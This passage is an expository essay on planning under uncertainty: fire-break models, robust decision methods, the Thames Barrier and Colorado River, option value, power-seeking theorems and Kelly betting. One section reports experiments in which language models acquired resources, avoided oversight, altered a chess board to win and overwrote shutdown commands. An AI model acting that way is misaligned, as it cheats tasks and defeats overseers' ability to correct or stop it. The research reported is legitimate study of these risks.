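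Protection against one danger can increase the harm from another. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, illustrate this with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid. If a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks are likely and leaves squares empty as firebreaks to save as many trees as possible. The best designs keep more than 90 per cent of the grid covered with living trees after a fire, far more than random planting could. They have small, well-protected patches where sparks are common and large ones where sparks are rare, so a spark in an unlikely place can burn many more trees.

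If the sparks start landing evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree planted in a firebreak can let a fire spread to the next patch. Fewer trees survive in a randomly planted forest, but the losses don't depend on where the sparks land or on any one tree.

In a simpler case, a forest has two halves of 50 trees each, one half gets 90 per cent of the sparks, and the designer can divide the forest into at most 12 patches. The best plan puts nine patches in the dangerous half and three in the other. It loses 6.7 trees per fire on average, compared with 8.3 for a plan with six patches in each half. But if the other half gets 90 per cent of the sparks instead, the first plan loses 15.6 trees, while the even plan still loses 8.3.

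*Complexity and robustness* (2002) argues that robustness and fragility inevitably go together in highly designed systems. A similar trade-off for linear feedback loops follows from Bode's law. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) finds a related one in linear networks, where a network that responds efficiently to outside signals is more sensitive to changes in its own connections. The forest model doesn't prove that every complex system has such a trade-off, and Carlson and Doyle say that it isn't meant to represent any real system.

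Some reported fragility also comes from poor design choices, and engineers can often design against a weakness once they know about it. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (1997), Keel and Bhattacharyya showed that some H-infinity controllers become unstable after tiny changes to their coefficients, which the designers had assumed would be exact. Makila replied in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (1998) that this problem was well known, came from badly chosen examples and was easy to fix by changing the design criteria. In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio add that the measure of fragility behind the original claim can be far too pessimistic.

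Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly accept less than the maximum yield to guard against weaknesses they don't know about. The even plan for the small forest does this, losing 25 per cent more trees than the best plan when the designer is right about the sparks. Its average loss stays the same if the sparks move, though neither plan protects the trees from beetles.

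## Choosing plans that hold up across many futures

Governments face a choice like the forest designer's when they build reservoirs and flood walls that may stand for a century. A control engineer can at least write down the set of models a controller has to tolerate, but people planning a reservoir may disagree about which models belong in that set and what would count as success.

The World Bank paper *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) counts both kinds of disagreement as deep uncertainty, along with not knowing how likely the possible futures are. The risk of a car crash is not deeply uncertain, because we can calculate it from plentiful records. No such records exist for a country's growth over the next fifty years.

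The parties to a large public investment usually settle on a forecast, and analysts then find the best plan for it. This works well if the forecast is accurate and nobody disputes it. But forecasters tend to be overconfident even about the near future. Kalra and colleagues cite a survey in which American economists gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the next year's economic growth. Growth fell outside the range in six of the 18 years from 1993 to 2010, about three times as often as it should have.

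Planners can start with a plan rather than a prediction, search for the futures in which the plan fails, and then ask whether those failures are worrying enough to justify changing it. People who expect different futures may still agree on a plan that does acceptably in all of them.

### Three plans for a sea wall

"Acceptably" can mean several things. Suppose a town is choosing between three plans for its sea wall. The table gives each plan's total cost in millions of pounds, including flood damage.

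| Plan | Sea rises slowly | Sea rises moderately | Sea rises fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the present wall | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| B: build a high wall now | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C: raise the wall in stages | 3 | 6 | 8 |

A cautious town might look only at the worst result of each plan, which is 20 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C, and choose B. Decision theorists call this rule maximin, because it maximises the minimum payoff.

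The town might instead want to avoid a choice that looks foolish afterwards. A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest plan in that future. Across the three futures, A has regrets of 0, 0 and 14, B has 3, 3 and 0, and C has 1, 4 and 2. Under the minimax regret rule, the town chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is again B.

Satisficing means setting a target and preferring the plan that meets it in the most futures. If the town can afford 6, B is the most robust plan because it meets the target in all three futures, while A and C meet it in two. If the town can afford only 4, B is the least robust because it meets the target in none, while A meets it in two and C in one.

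If the town trusts a set of probabilities, it can compare the plans' average costs. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for slow, moderate and fast rise, A costs 3.8 on average, C 4.4 and B 5.1. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C costs 4.9, B 5.2 and A 5.6. Shifting 0.1 of probability from slow to fast rise therefore changes A from the cheapest plan to the most expensive.

Adding a plan that nobody would choose can also change which plan wins under minimax regret. Suppose a contractor offers a fourth plan that costs nothing if the sea rises slowly and 30 otherwise. Neither cautious rule would select it, but it raises B's regret under slow rise from 3 to 5, while C's largest regret stays at 4, so C replaces B as the minimax-regret choice. A claim that a plan is robust is therefore incomplete without the criterion, the target and the alternatives.

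### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the best-known method of this kind, Robust Decision Making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how they used it with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change.

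The analysts simulated the plan in 200 futures running to 2030, which differed in climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency carried out the plan. They counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the futures.

They then looked for what the failures had in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered. The failures occurred only when rainfall fell by at least a tenth, the share of it that soaked into the aquifers fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. The agency could therefore prepare for a specific danger instead of worrying about the climate in general.

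The analysts then tested revised versions of the plan. In one, the agency took the same early steps but compared supply with demand every five years and invested more if the gap passed a set limit. This reduced the number of failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years, and that version failed in 25 cases. Adopting every improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures, but it would have been harder to carry out.

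Most of the improvement came from feedback, and the simulated agency always checked on time and always acted. A real agency that took the same early steps but ignored the limit would have the same 120 failures as the original plan.

The method can also show which disagreements matter. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress debated renewing the scheme in 2007, its budget office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of simulations and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, and how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured property owners. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. At almost any other level of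 compensation, the scheme saved taxpayers money, and Congress renewed it.

The town can use the same method to work out which probabilities would make each plan cheapest on average. If the probability of moderate rise stays at 30 per cent, A is cheapest when the probability of fast rise is below about 15 per cent, C is cheapest between 15 and 27.5 per cent, and B is cheapest above that. The council then only has to agree on which of these three ranges the probability of fast rise falls in, rather than on an exact figure.

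Info-gap theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a plan misses its target. Suppose the town estimates the probability of fast rise at 10 per cent and its average cost must not exceed 5.5. A meets this target up to a probability of 19 per cent, C up to 32 and B up to 50, so B is the most robust. If the limit is 4.5, A meets it up to 14 per cent and C up to 12, while B misses it even if the estimate is right. The answer depends on both the target and the initial estimate, which is a problem if nobody has a good estimate.

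### Tipping points and triggers

Robust Decision Making tests whole plans, while Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013, puts more weight on the order and timing of measures. Planners first work out each measure's tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its objective. They then map the measures that could follow it, showing which ones allow a later switch and which do not. They choose signposts to monitor, such as sea level, and set a trigger for each, a value at which work on the next measure has to begin.

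The trigger has to come before the tipping point, because building takes time. Suppose a wall becomes too low once the sea has risen 50 cm, and raising it takes 15 years. If the sea rises 3.6 mm a year, it will rise about 5 cm during the work, so the trigger should be about 45 cm. At 10 mm a year, it will rise 15 cm, so the trigger should be 35 cm.

Planners who use pathways therefore still need forecasts, but only as far ahead as the lead time of the next measure, just as the train driver in the earlier example needed to see as far as the stopping distance. If a measure takes thirty years to build, they need a thirty-year forecast, however often they revise the map.

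### The Thames Barrier

London's flood plan was one of the first large projects to work this way. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, has protected the city from North Sea storm surges since the early 1980s. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, began Thames Estuary 2100, a six-year study of what should follow it. The study cost about £16 million.

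The central estimate was that extreme water levels would rise by 90 cm by 2100. Scientists first put the worst plausible rise at 4.2 metres and later reduced it to 2.7 metres. The planners asked how much rise each measure could handle, rather than choosing one figure. After 20 to 30 cm, smaller defences along the estuary would need raising. At 60 to 70 cm, operators could turn the barrier's gates beyond their normal closed position to gain height. An improved version of the existing system could handle about 2.3 metres, while a rise of 4.2 metres would require a permanent barrage across the river.

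These pathways involved the same steps until the sea had risen more than 50 cm. The worst case changed the ranking of the long-term options but not the agency's immediate task, which was to maintain and improve the existing walls. The agency could leave the largest decision until about 2050, and its 2012 plan did so.

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and rewrites the plan every ten. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reported that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by an average of 1.4 mm a year since 1911 but 3.6 mm a year since 1990. When a review finds that the sea is rising faster, the agency keeps the planned height of each wall and changes the date by which the wall must reach it.

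The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought forward the date for raising walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the date for choosing the barrier's long-term replacement from 2050 to 2040.

The first change came mainly from wear on the barrier. Because the walls upstream are low, the barrier has to close against more high tides as the sea rises, and every closure leaves less time for maintenance. The agency wants no more than 50 closures a year on average. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes the simulations used to set the new date. They combine sea-level rise with storm surges, tidal cycles that last for years, river flow and the accuracy of flood warnings. The agency acted on a new forecast rather than waiting for a tide gauge to reach a set mark, but the forecast was about a narrower question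 than the height of the sea in 2100.

The second change was made because the planners had underestimated how long their own institutions would take to respond, although they had studied uncertainty about the sea in great detail. The agency still expects to need the replacement by 2070, but it now allows 30 years for planning and construction, up from about 20 in the 2012 plan. It also allows ten to fifteen years for planning the downstream upgrades, up from five.

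Even the revised dates may be too late. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, says officials have told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion. The officials expect closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the upstream walls are due. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. If it does, ministers would have to decide by 2030 to have it ready by 2060, and it is already too late to have it ready by 2050.

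The reviews showed that the plan was running late, which a fixed plan would have had no procedure for finding out. But moving a deadline costs nothing, and the expensive work is still to come. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* puts the cost of carrying out the plan at £16 billion. Until the agency has raised the walls and chosen a new barrier, London is better evidence that planners can revise a plan than that they can act on one in time.

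### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states, as well as parts of Mexico. In 2010 the states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the main dams, began studying the river's next 50 years. They used Robust Decision Making to simulate the river in 23,508 futures, each with a different combination of river flow, demand and reservoir operating rules.

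One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, at least 1,000 feet above sea level. The study found that existing management was likely to miss this target if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million (about 16 cubic kilometres). The historical record already contained such conditions.

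The analysts then tested four packages of conservation, water reuse, desalination and similar measures. A simulated manager checked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years, and started the next measure on the list whenever they fell below set limits. In futures where supply declined, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. Starting measures earlier prevented more failures but led to more spending on measures that later proved unnecessary.

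In a 2015 follow-up study, Bloom turned the results into a schedule. On one path, with flows below the historical average and a severe drought, managers would find 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030 and then review the evidence. If supply was declining severely, they would need more than 3.6 million during the 2030s. Bloom also found many futures in which no package was enough. If the probability of severe decline were about 30 per cent, the basin would probably need larger changes, such as water markets or new pricing.

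The basin began work on the measures nearly everyone supported, but conditions worsened. The existing rules for the two reservoirs dated from 2007 and were due to expire in 2026. In July 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) described 26 years of drought and expected the lowest snowpack ever observed. Longwell (2026) reports in *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years* that both reservoirs had reached record lows that year. The Water Resources Research Center's *Reclamation Releases Colorado River FEIS* (2026) reports that there was still no consensus on new long-term rules at the end of July.

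The federal government acted without one. On 21 August it adopted a framework for 2027 to 2036, under which it will issue new operating rules every two years within fixed limits. *Interior Releases Colorado River ROD and Inaugural Guidelines* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Hart, says Arizona's allocation "plummets" under the first set of rules.

The study had described the danger fourteen years earlier, so a lack of foresight does not explain the deadlock. Its methods are meant to help people agree on a decision even when they disagree about the future, and they work best when there is a plan every party can accept. On the Colorado, the parties also had to decide who would go without water, and modeling more futures could not resolve that. Rules that last two years instead of nearly twenty will shorten the feedback lag considerably, but the parties will have to renegotiate five times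 in a decade.

Neither river case shows how often adaptive plans work, because plans that become famous are a poor sample. To find out, someone would have to follow many plans for decades and record whether the people in charge acted when a trigger was reached.

### Objections to the methods

The share of simulated futures in which a plan fails depends on which futures the analysts choose, so statisticians may suspect that the choice implicitly assigns probabilities. In the California study, the original plan failed in 60 per cent of cases. Had the analysts added another 100 dry cases in which it failed, the figure would have been 73 per cent, with no change in the climate. Such a share is a probability only if the analysts sampled the futures in proportion to their likelihood, and under deep uncertainty they don't know how to do that.

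Defenders reply that the count is only a way to compare plans and find their weak points. Adding more dry cases would not change the three conditions that made the water plan fail. Somebody still has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to spend money on, but only at the end, and only for one combination of events instead of every uncertain factor. This is a good reply when the choice stays the same across the disputed range, as it largely did for terrorism insurance. It is less helpful to the town with the sea wall, whose choice depends on whether the chance of fast sea-level rise is 10 or 20 per cent.

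The criteria also rank plans differently, so an advocate has some freedom to pick whichever one favours a preferred plan. Analysts can limit this by agreeing on the target before they run the simulations and by reporting several criteria together. They cannot remove the differences in ranking, which reflect the fact that some towns could survive a loss of 20 and others could not.

A harder problem is that a simulation, like the imaginary opponent in robust control, cannot add a danger that nobody has listed. Kalra and colleagues show forecasts from the 1970s of how much energy the United States would use in 2000. The forecasts included a margin for error, but nearly all were far too high, because the forecasters assumed that a century-old link between energy use and economic growth would continue, and it broke after the oil shock of 1973. More computing power would not have helped, because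 running the same model ten thousand times would only have explored the margin for error without revealing the break. A more intelligent planner, though, might have listed more dangers.

Feedback offers some protection against problems that the planners never considered. A trigger tied to the level of Lake Mead responds to anything that lowers the lake, just as a thermostat responds to a cold flask wherever it came from. But the trigger acts only after the water has fallen, and it helps only if the available measures are strong enough to deal with the new problem.

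It can also be hard to tell whether a trigger has been reached. Suppose a river's yearly flow varies with a standard deviation of 4 million acre-feet, and its true average drops by 2 million. A five-year average has a standard error of about 1.8 million, so the drop barely stands out from ordinary variation. It takes 16 years of data for the drop to reach twice the standard error. The Environment Agency had this problem in 2021, when it found that rivers feeding the estuary were carrying more water but could not tell whether the change would last. A more sensitive trigger would react sooner, but it would also set off expensive work after a run of years that were unusual only by chance.

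Officials may also see a trigger and do nothing, because acting imposes costs now and waiting leaves those costs to a successor. Planners can make inaction harder by writing down in advance who must act, by what date and with what money. After its partners complained that responsibilities under the London plan were unclear, the Environment Agency clarified who was responsible for each part in its 2023 update.

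## The value of keeping options open and gathering resources

London's flood planners could put off choosing a new barrier for decades because every pathway began with the same repairs. Economists have developed a theory of what such a delay is worth. It is a good first test of the accumulation claim because it describes someone who doesn't know what will happen and wants to be well placed when it does.

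### What waiting is worth

Suppose a firm can build a factory for 1,600 and cannot recover the money once it has built. The factory will earn 200 this year and then, with equal probability, either 300 or 100 a year forever. The interest rate is 10 per cent. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses the same example with amounts half as large.

At this interest rate, 200 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 2,000 today. The later income averages 200 a year, so the factory is worth 2,200 and building it now brings an average profit of 600. Business schools usually teach students to invest whenever this figure is positive.

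If the firm waits a year, it learns what the income will be and builds only if it is 300. In that case it receives income worth 3,000 today and pays 1,600 next year, the equivalent of 1,455 today. It makes 1,545 half the time and nothing otherwise, or about 773 on average, which is 173 more than it would make by building now.

If the income rises, waiting costs the firm only 55, because the year's interest it saves on the 1,600 offsets most of the 200 it misses. If the income falls, waiting saves the firm from a loss of 400. The firm should therefore wait unless it puts the probability of a rise above 88 per cent.

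A firm with perfect foresight would build now if the income was going to rise and never build if it was going to fall. It would make 800 on average, so waiting gains 173 of the 200 that foresight could add.

| Later income per year | Build now | Wait a year | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or 150 | 600 | 545 | 600 |
| 300 or 100 | 600 | 773 | 800 |
| 350 or 50 | 600 | 1,023 | 1,050 |
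| 400 or 0 | 600 | 1,273 | 1,300 |

Greater uncertainty favours waiting because the firm can refuse to build when the news is bad. In the top row, the factory is worth building even at the lower income, so the news would not change the firm's decision and it should build at once. Further down, waiting avoids larger and larger losses. Raising only the higher income would not affect the choice between building now and waiting. If it were 500 instead of 300, with the lower income still 100, both strategies would gain 1,000 and waiting would still be ahead by 173.

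Pindyck also analyses a project whose value never stops fluctuating. Suppose the interest rate is 4 per cent and each year of delay costs 4 per cent of the project's value in lost income. By his formula, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost if the value typically moves by 20 per cent a year, or about 2.8 times its cost if it moves by 30 per cent.

More uncertainty makes an opportunity more valuable and its owner slower to use it. In the mid-1980s, the price of oil fell and future prices became less certain. Pindyck thinks this uncertainty explains why oil companies then paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them.

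### Learning before acting

Environmental economists had found a similar effect earlier. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry that year studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore.

Suppose developing a valley would bring 100 in the next period, while preserving it would bring 40 or 140 with equal chance, depending on whether its rare plants turn out to have medical uses. Preservation is worth 90 on average, so a planner who compares averages will develop the valley. But a planner who leaves it alone until the answer is known can choose the better use, which brings 100 or 140, for an average of 120. The extra 20 is the quasi-option value. The planner should leave the valley alone unless developing it immediately would bring at least 20 more in the present period.

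If D is the later benefit of development and P that of preservation, the quasi-option value is

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

where E means the average over possible futures. It cannot be negative, because choosing after learning is never worse on average than choosing before.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that quasi-option value is the same quantity as the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment. The two are closely related but can differ. If the firm in the factory example waited without learning anything, it would make 545. Learning adds 227, which is the quasi-option value. The delay itself costs 55 compared with building now, which leaves the 173 that Dixit and Pindyck would count as option value.

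The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the conditions for a quasi-option value. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But information often arrives only if someone acts. A company has to test a drug to find out whether it works, for example, and in such cases the wish to learn is a reason to act, preferably on a small scale.

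### When fewer options are better

If there is a probability *q* that a rival will take the factory site during the year, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 773. This falls below 600, the value of building now, once *q* exceeds about 22 per cent, and the firm should then build now. When later income is more uncertain, waiting is worthwhile even at a higher risk of losing the site. If that income will be either 400 or nothing, the threshold is 53 per cent.

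Rivalry also makes foresight more valuable. A firm that can foresee the income doesn't have to wait to learn it, so it still makes 800. Without a rival, foresight is worth 27 more than waiting. Once the risk of losing the site passes 22 per cent, foresight is worth 200, because a firm that cannot foresee the income has to build without knowing it.

Competition can lead firms to give up the option to wait. Suppose two firms want the same site, and a coin toss decides who gets it if they move in the same year. Each makes 386 on average if both wait, and 300 if both move now. But a firm that moves while the other waits makes 600 and leaves the other with nothing, so each does better by moving now, whatever the other does. A binding agreement to wait would raise each firm's average from 300 to 386.

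Giving up options can also help in bargaining. In a 1956 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a house worth $20,000 to a buyer, whose owner would sell for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He can no longer gain from paying more, so the owner's best choice is to accept $16,000, provided the owner knows about the bet and believes the buyer cannot escape it. If a similar bet commits the owner to a higher price, there is no sale.

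Keeping options open also has drawbacks. The owner of an empty building plot collects no rent. In Pindyck's model of a project whose value fluctuates, if each year of delay costs 4 per cent of the project's value, the firm should wait to build until the project is worth twice its cost. If delay costs 8 per cent, it should build once the project is worth 1.4 times its cost. If delay cost nothing, the firm would never build. Choosing also takes effort, and Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that it can be rational to prefer a short, curated list to a long menu. He adds that having more options than other people may cause resentment and competition.

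### Resources as options on many things

If demand for steel falls, the owner of a steel plant cannot recover much of the money spent on it, because the plant can only make steel. Cash, energy and computing power have many uses, so holding them is like holding options on many projects at once.

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would want things such as resources whatever their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. In his version, some intermediate aims would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had imagined a machine that, when told to prove the Riemann hypothesis,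 a famous mathematical conjecture, turned the whole planet into computers to help with the proof.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. To illustrate their theorem, suppose an agent stands at a junction. Room A is on the left, and a hall on the right leads to rooms B and C. Once the agent enters any of the three rooms, it can never leave. Each room gives a fixed reward at every step, and the agent wants the highest average reward in the long run.

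Suppose the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. They can be distributed among the three rooms in six ways. The agent should go left only in the two cases where room A has the reward of 3, and right in the other four.

Turner and colleagues prove a general result. If the long-run outcomes of one option include a copy of another option's outcomes, meaning the same pattern with different labels, then for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the option with more outcomes as favour the one with fewer. If being switched off is the option with fewer outcomes, most rearrangements favour staying on.

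"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could achieve from there across many possible goals. Suppose each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that can only stay in room A has a power of 1/2, and an agent in the hall, which can choose between two rooms, has 2/3. With *n* rooms to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1). The second room adds 0.17 and the tenth adds less than 0.01, so in this simple case extra options soon add little.

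The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent always acts optimally. If the hall had a million doors and only two led anywhere good, an agent that didn't know which two would gain little from being there. Turner and colleagues make the same point about lottery tickets. You could pick the winning one, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win.
- The agent cannot go back. If it could leave room A, trying the left side first would cost it almost nothing.
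- There are finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are not like this.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. In practice, designers try to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour.

Seeking power can also be a waste of time. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route gives the agent more power than another (3/4 versus 2/3), but the lower-power route is better for two thirds of goals because the other is a detour for them. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

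### Does usefulness imply pursuit?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent might not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he were sure he would not be caught, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without wanting to obliterate every competitor.

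Thorstad also objects to the counting of rearrangements. Suppose the designers replace room A with Dreamland, a network of a hundred rooms that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. By the logic of the theorem, most rearrangements now favour going left, so designers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If one replies that a sensible agent would treat the hundred identical rooms as one, then the number of rooms is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

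This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict how AI systems will behave. It is a weaker objection to the accumulation claim, that gathering options helps an agent that has a goal but cannot foresee how to reach it. Suppose the agent at the junction knows what it wants but not which room contains it. If it can look into both rooms from the hall, going right is worth 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 for going left. If it has to pick a door without looking, both directions are worth 1/2. Extra rooms help only if they differ and the agent can learn which is better before choosing, as in the case of the valley.

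Gallow asks what a superintelligence would do if its desires were chosen at random. In a single decision between two acts, it would be equally likely to prefer either. In a series of decisions, it would tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later, and often acts that keep its desires unchanged. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources or survival. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to keep desires unchanged, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

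He illustrates the difference with Russian roulette. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Suppose agents with random desires each pick a complete plan at the start and stick to it. Far more would play than take the safe option, because far more of the possible plans begin with playing. Playing doesn't put them in a stronger position, so the number of choices ahead is a poor measure of how strong an agent's position is.

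Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proposes a better way to compare positions, based on the sets of probabilities over outcomes that an agent could bring about from each. If one position allows everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If it expands what the agent can bring about in every direction, as more money might, almost any agent will choose it and will even run some risk to get it. Gallow had objected that defining power as an ability to achieve one's ends that has no drawbacks makes its value trivial. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but informative, since they also cover survival and free information, which an agent can always ignore.

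In real decisions, one position rarely offers everything that another does. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

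| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance if it can triple one |
|---|---|---|
| Content with nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Content with only one | 11% | 25% |

An agent that mainly needs to avoid disaster should choose the first position, and one pursuing a rare success should choose the second. So even an agent that cannot forecast has to know roughly what kind of goal it has. Tarsney thinks the ranking matters most for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because a position from which an agent can bring about almost anything is attractive for almost any goal. In a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options, he expects the thesis to be much less useful for prediction.

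### Do trained models seek power?

Experiments on language models mostly test whether they seek power, the question that concerns Thorstad. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put leading models in charge of a simulated computer system and looked for behaviour such as acquiring resources, avoiding oversight or protecting themselves beyond what the task required. After correcting for scoring errors, they estimated that the rate of such behaviour ranged from zero to about 5 per cent, depending on the model. The test detected power-seeking every time they explicitly told models to seek power, so the low rates are unlikely to come from an insensitive test. Other problems were more common, including exploiting loopholes in instructions and resisting changes to goals.

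*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested whether ten models would break important instructions to get a task done, for example by acquiring resources or resisting shutdown. They did so in relatively few of the 1,680 trials, and this did not necessarily involve strategic planning against people.

Other tests have produced more striking behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which models playing chess against Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when told that they could not win normally. In another, researchers asked models to shut themselves down partway through some maths problems, and some models overwrote the shutdown command even after being told not to. This is hard to interpret. A model may resist shutdown because it has worked out that it needs to keep running, or because training has given it a strong habit of finishing tasks.

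These results fit Thorstad's view that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, at least for present models in these settings. They provide little evidence about the accumulation claim. A better test would let a model gather resources before being told what task they were for, then compare its results with those of a model that had gathered none.

### Knowing which position is stronger

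Gathering resources is often useful even when an agent cannot predict how it will use them. A reservoir manager who cannot predict next summer's demand still knows that a fuller reservoir is usually better. A chess player can prefer to be a rook ahead without knowing where the rook will be needed. Receding-horizon planning needs a value for the state in which each short plan ends, called the terminal cost, and such judgements can supply it. They also let an agent prepare for events beyond its prediction horizon. If its resources keep growing, an early gain may still matter long after any forecast has failed.

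These judgements are less reliable when other agents respond. When people want different things and won't give way, one agent can get its way only if the others can't stop it. Power isn't always scarce in this way. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings.

Suppose four countries have armies of equal size and one doubles its army. It is now stronger than any other country alone, but weaker than the other three together. If its growth leads them to form an alliance, it may be worse off than before. To decide whether to expand, it has to predict how the others will react, and a larger army does not make that prediction easier.

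## Compounding small advantages through repeated bets

A country that doubles its army may provoke an alliance against it. Small gains attract less attention, and they can add up to just as much if each one increases the stake available for the next. A gambler who wins slightly more often than chance can become rich this way without forecasting beyond the next bet. The theory of bet sizing makes this claim about accumulation exact.

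### Kelly's rule

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who learns baseball results over a private wire and can still bet on them at even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should stake everything each time. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest average wealth, but the gambler will eventually go broke. Kelly therefore looked for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

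Suppose the gambler wins each bet with probability p and always stakes a fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so over many bets the logarithm of wealth grows at an average rate per bet of

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Growth is fastest where a small change in f makes no difference, which is where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving this gives

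f = 2p − 1.

The quantity 2p − 1 is the gambler's edge, the average profit per pound staked. The rule is to stake a fraction of wealth equal to the edge, and nothing if there is no edge.

A gambler who wins 55 per cent of the time should therefore stake 10 per cent of their wealth on each bet. Wealth then grows by about 0.5 per cent per bet and doubles in about 138 bets. The table shows what happens to £1 over 1,000 bets with this win rate. Typical wealth is the median, which half of gamblers would exceed.

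| Stake | Growth per bet | Typical wealth | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | £43 | £147 |
| 10% | 0.50% | £150 | £21,000 |
| 20% | −0.01% | £0.87 | £400 million |
| 30% | −1.6% | almost nothing | £7 trillion |

Staking twice the Kelly amount brings growth to about zero, even though every bet is favourable. With a 20 per cent stake, a win followed by a loss leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original sum, and the surplus of wins over losses only just makes up for this. The averages in the last two rows are huge because a tiny number of very lucky gamblers win almost all the money.

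### More bets or better bets

When the stake equals the edge, growth per bet is roughly half the square of the edge. Over n bets, the logarithm of wealth therefore rises by about

n × (2p − 1)²/2.

Betting twice as often doubles this figure, while doubling the edge quadruples it. Raising accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent therefore has the same effect as making four times as many bets. An agent with 51 per cent accuracy needs 25 times as many bets to match one with 55 per cent.

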